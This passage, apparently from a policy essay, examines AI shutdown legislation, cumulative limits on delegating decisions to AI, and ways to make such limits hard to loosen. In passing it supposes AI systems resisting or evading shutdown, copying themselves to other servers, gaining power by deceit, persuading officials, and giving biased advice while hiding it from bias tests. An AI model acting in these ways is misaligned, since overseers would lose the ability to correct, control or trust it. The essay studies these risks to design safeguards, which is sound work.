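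The AI Kill Switch Act has the most specific triggers, and several concern behaviour that may come before any harm. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could first order a company to restrict access or disable one capability, and shut the model down only if the danger required it. Companies could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, according to Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*.

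The bill's definitions leave a large gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the incident that inspired it. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wanted it passed before the end of the year.

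California's proposals come from a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that Governor Gavin Newsom presented on 18 November. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, though a developer could ask a court to block it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. Companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and might assign them to companies rather than let companies choose their own.

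Several of these triggers are standards that an official would have to interpret in a crisis. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes California's emergency power for this, along with the SAFE AI Act, an outline that three members of Congress published on 19 November. The outline would let officials stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, likewise finds it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown and when one would be justified. A company that wanted to keep its model running, or the model itself, could exploit this vagueness by arguing that the danger was serious but not yet immediate.

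### Why a catastrophe trigger misses slow change

The benefits agency described earlier, whose AI tools settle 18,000 claims a month, would never come near these triggers. Suppose the tools wrongly refuse 1% of claims and each mistake costs a claimant $4,000. At about $8.6 million a year, the damage would take more than a century to reach $1 billion, and no single event would have caused it. Gomez and colleagues note that California's current law, SB 53, defines a catastrophe by what happens in a single incident and has no provision for adding incidents up.

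Even if the agency's tools made no mistakes, people could lose influence because AI systems did their work well and nobody wanted to take it back. This could happen without deaths, damage or any system resisting shutdown. A trigger based on concealment or sabotage could catch a misaligned system gaining power by deceit, if monitors noticed, but it wouldn't catch a transfer of power driven by competition or convenience.

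One power in California's report could work against gradual change. The state could cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could set a threshold for that amount. CalMatters' *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026), an opinion article by the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky, goes further by proposing to make delegated authority in general "a first-class part of AI safety".

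Emergency powers are still worth having, since a slow transfer of power could end in a sudden crisis. But a legislature that passes them also needs a cumulative line to deal with the slow transfer itself, with a much lower threshold and a much milder consequence.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that campaigners asked California to lower the catastrophe threshold after the summer's incidents because SB 53 requires reports mainly when people die or are injured. A lower threshold would cover more incidents like the Hugging Face breach, but no threshold for harm can measure how many decisions people have handed over to AI systems.

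### Lines that people tightened

Legislators and regulators relaxed the bank, deficit and television limits over the years. Governments have repeatedly tightened other limits. The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end nearly all use by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for industrial countries to 1996.

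The treaty made this unusually easy. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years. If the parties want to cut a listed chemical faster, they can adjust the schedule by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrial countries. The adjustment binds every party about six months later without ratification by national parliaments, though adding a new chemical does require ratification.

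Outsiders can also check compliance, because anyone with the right instruments can measure these gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the yearly average concentration of fine particles, which are small enough to enter the lungs and bloodstream. It set the limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, and lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review the limit every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee, and forbids it to weigh compliance costs when it sets the limit. In 2006, the EPA kept the limit at 15 against the committee's advice. A court found its explanation inadequate in 2009 and sent the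 limit back to the agency for reconsideration.

The EPA's leaders can still weaken the process. In 2018 they dismissed a panel of particle experts that assisted the committee, and in 2020 they kept the limit at 12. In November 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, asked a federal court to strike down its own limit of 9. Scheduled reviews and a duty to give reasons made the limit harder to relax but could not guarantee it would stay tight.

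Both lines had regular reviews that began with evidence of harm, so tightening them didn't depend on a scandal. In both cases, someone outside the regulated industry could also measure the result. The relaxed lines mostly lacked such reviews, and the companies or governments bound by them did much of the arguing for change. A few cases aren't enough to tell which feature mattered most, though. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from chemical companies developing substitutes for CFCs, which made each further cut cheaper.

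Technology will probably help limits on AI decisions less than it helped the Montreal Protocol. The substitute for an AI system's decision is usually a person's decision, and people may become relatively more expensive as AI improves and staff lose practice. A limit could therefore become harder to defend each year, so its advocates should rely more on reviews and on rules for changing the limit.

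### A custodian with its own figures

Governments that forecast their own budgets tend to be optimistic. The economists Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that eurozone governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were already above the 3% limit. These governments wrongly predicted that their deficits would soon fall, which let them appear to comply without cutting anything. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution made the forecasts.

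About 50 countries now have a fiscal council, a public body that checks the government's figures but usually can't change the budget. A 2019 study by Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues linked these councils to more accurate forecasts and better compliance with fiscal rules. Countries that already cared about sound budgets may have been more likely to create a council, which may explain part of the link.

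Fiscal councils are vulnerable to the governments they check. Hungary's was less than two years old when it criticised the government's plans in 2010, and parliament then removed the funding for its staff. In 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's fiscal council. Bond prices fell sharply, and the government soon reversed most of the cuts. A 2024 law now requires the office to publish its own assessment if a government announces a major fiscal measure without a forecast.

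These cases suggest how a city or state could set up a custodian for limits on AI. The custodian should have a budget that the council can't cut in the middle of a term, members whom the mayor can't dismiss for an unwelcome finding, and the right to publish without permission. It should also compute the figures itself, because if it depends on the vendor's numbers, it can only confirm what the vendor has chosen to count.

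AI companies are harder to oversee than budgets because they employ many of the people who understand their systems. According to CalMatters, a METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. If the state assigned auditors, a company could no longer replace one it disliked. Companies would lose some control over who sees their secrets, and an assigned auditor might know less about the product than one the company had picked. Auditors could also still hope for jobs at the company later, so the state might have to restrict such moves.

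### Making a line harder to loosen than to tighten

Some amendment rules make a threshold as hard to tighten as to loosen. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. This prevents an official from relaxing the threshold alone, but it equally prevents one from tightening it. Because training grows more efficient each year, a fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models, so a rule that makes every change difficult lets the threshold loosen in practice.

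The alternative is to make limits quick to tighten and slow to relax. In the city, the custodian could lower the AI purchasing cap from 20% to 15% immediately if it published its reasons. Raising the cap would require two council votes, six months apart, and evidence from someone who didn't stand to gain. The gap between votes would help guard against a persuasive AI system. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on people's attitudes had mostly faded five to ten months later. Much of the AI system's initial effect on council members would therefore have worn off by the second vote, although the system could argue again.

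Evidence from a trial would help more than another argument. In the earlier example, AI systems wrote convincing cases for 19 sound proposals and 76 unsound ones, so officials who relied on the arguments would be right only 20% of the time. Suppose each proposal had to go through a six-month trial in one department, which 80% of the sound proposals and 10% of the unsound ones would pass. About 15 sound proposals and 8 unsound ones would pass, so officials who approved those would be right two-thirds of the time. However, the trial would delay good proposals by six months, and about four sound ones would fail.

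A line that is easy to tighten can also become too strict. If the custodian cut the cap by a tenth every two years as a precaution, the cap would fall from 20% to about 12% in ten years, even if AI had become no more dangerous. One remedy is to let an emergency tightening expire after a year unless a full review confirms it. Expiry would return the cap to its previous level but could not raise it further.

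Some exceptions will be necessary, and the Montreal Protocol has a good procedure for them. Farmers in many countries used methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in the soil. After the general phase-out in industrial countries in 2005, the parties could allow a country to keep using a set amount on a named crop if there was no feasible alternative. Countries applied again for later years, technical experts reviewed the applications, and the amounts were public. The United States received permission for about 9,500 tonnes in 2005 and 235 tonnes in 2016, and then stopped applying.

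A waiver from a limit on AI could follow the same pattern. The city would publish who holds the waiver, how much extra purchasing it allows, the reason for it, and the date it ends. All waivers would count towards a separate maximum, so that a series of small exceptions couldn't replace the cap. This would add paperwork, and a department with a permanent need would have to reapply each year. But officials would have to ask publicly to renew a waiver, whereas a permanent one continues unless somebody objects.

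People also need to practise the response. California's report recommends regular independent tests of shutdown procedures, including whether a model can resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*). If the benefits agency switched off its AI tools for a typical working day, its staff would have about 860 claims on top of their usual 1,500, so some claimants would wait longer. But the agency would learn, before an emergency, how long the backlog took to clear and whether its staff still knew how to settle those claims.

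### Letting AI help set the line

People may soon want AI systems to help choose thresholds, since the task involves more evidence than a small office can read. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares this with a legislature delegating power to an agency. The legislature delegates because the agency knows more about some subject, but the legislature's own lack of knowledge makes it hard to tell whether the agency is doing what it should. Agencies can drift from their purpose, or the industries they regulate can capture them.

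Administrative law manages this without requiring judges to be experts. American agencies must follow an "intelligible principle" set by Congress, hear from the public and give their true reasons, which courts can check against the evidence. Caputo suggests that an AI company could let an AI system research and propose a threshold for safety testing under similar conditions. The system would work from clear guidance and explain its proposal, and an accountable person might still make the final decision. Caputo also suggests that people may need to design critical risk thresholds themselves, or let AI design them only under close human instruction.

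An AI system that proposes a limit on AI has a worse conflict of interest than an ordinary agency, because the limit may apply to the system itself, to copies of it or to its developer's products. Requiring reasons is also weaker protection against a system that is very good at producing them. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to check a system's real reasons by examining its internal activity or its written reasoning. Requiring reasons might eventually work better for AI systems than for human officials, whose thoughts nobody can inspect, but current methods can't guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones.

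A city could reduce the conflict by using the AI system only to find evidence and search for ways around a proposed cap, and letting people choose the level. It could also test for bias by giving the system the same records twice, once with a statement that the cap will apply to products from the system's own developer and once with a competitor's name instead. If the system recommends 30% for its own developer and 20% for the competitor, its advice isn't reliable. A biased system could recognise the test and give matching answers, so a match would be weaker evidence than a difference.

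A simpler safeguard is to let an AI system's recommendations to tighten a limit go straight to the custodian, but to require that any recommendation to loosen one have support from people who reached the same conclusion without the system's help. The city would lose some good advice, and an AI system from one company could still recommend limits that mainly hurt that company's rivals.

### When a line goes out of date or invites more delegation

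Critics argue that fixed lines go out of date, and the history of early trading halts supports this. Exchanges first defined the halts by a fall in points. In 1988 the trigger for the first halt was 250 points, about 12% of the Dow Jones index. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was less than 5%. On 27 October 1997 the rule closed the markets early after a fall of about 7%, far smaller than the crash that had led to the rule. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. A limit on AI can avoid this problem by using a percentage or an inflation-adjusted amount from the start, but it will still go out of date as models improve.

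People may also take a line as approval of everything below it. A manager who has delegated 12% of purchasing may treat a 20% cap as permission to delegate another 8%. The EU's deficit limit appears to have had a similar effect on cautious governments. The city can make clear that its general duty to supervise AI applies at every level, and start reporting well below the cap, though neither measure fully removes the temptation. If nearly all departments would have stayed at 5% without a rule, a 20% cap could do more harm than good, so the city should check how much they already delegate before it announces a number.

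The most serious objection is that a line may become impossible to enforce. *The Closing Window* examines 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The reversible ones include AI companies' political influence and countries' refusal to allow inspections. Society's dependence on AI is among the difficult ones. These ratings are one researcher's judgements and concern limits on training new models more than limits on delegation.

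A shutdown power that works against a company's data centre today could fail once copies of the model are elsewhere. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, but a small cluster can run the finished model. The largest open models take up around a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, so a government could never be sure that every copy was gone. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that officials would struggle to disable models already running on independent outside servers.

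*The Closing Window* recommends caution because people may not recognise the point of no return until it has passed. This is a reason to review limits on delegation on some fixed dates, as well as when a set level is reached. If measurement fails, a tripwire never fires, but a review every two years would at least show that the figures had stopped making sense. The same risk is also a reason to fund the means of enforcement before anyone needs them. A city that wants to be able to cancel its AI contracts in five years has to keep enough buyers who can do the work without AI, even in years when the auditor's figures show no need for them.
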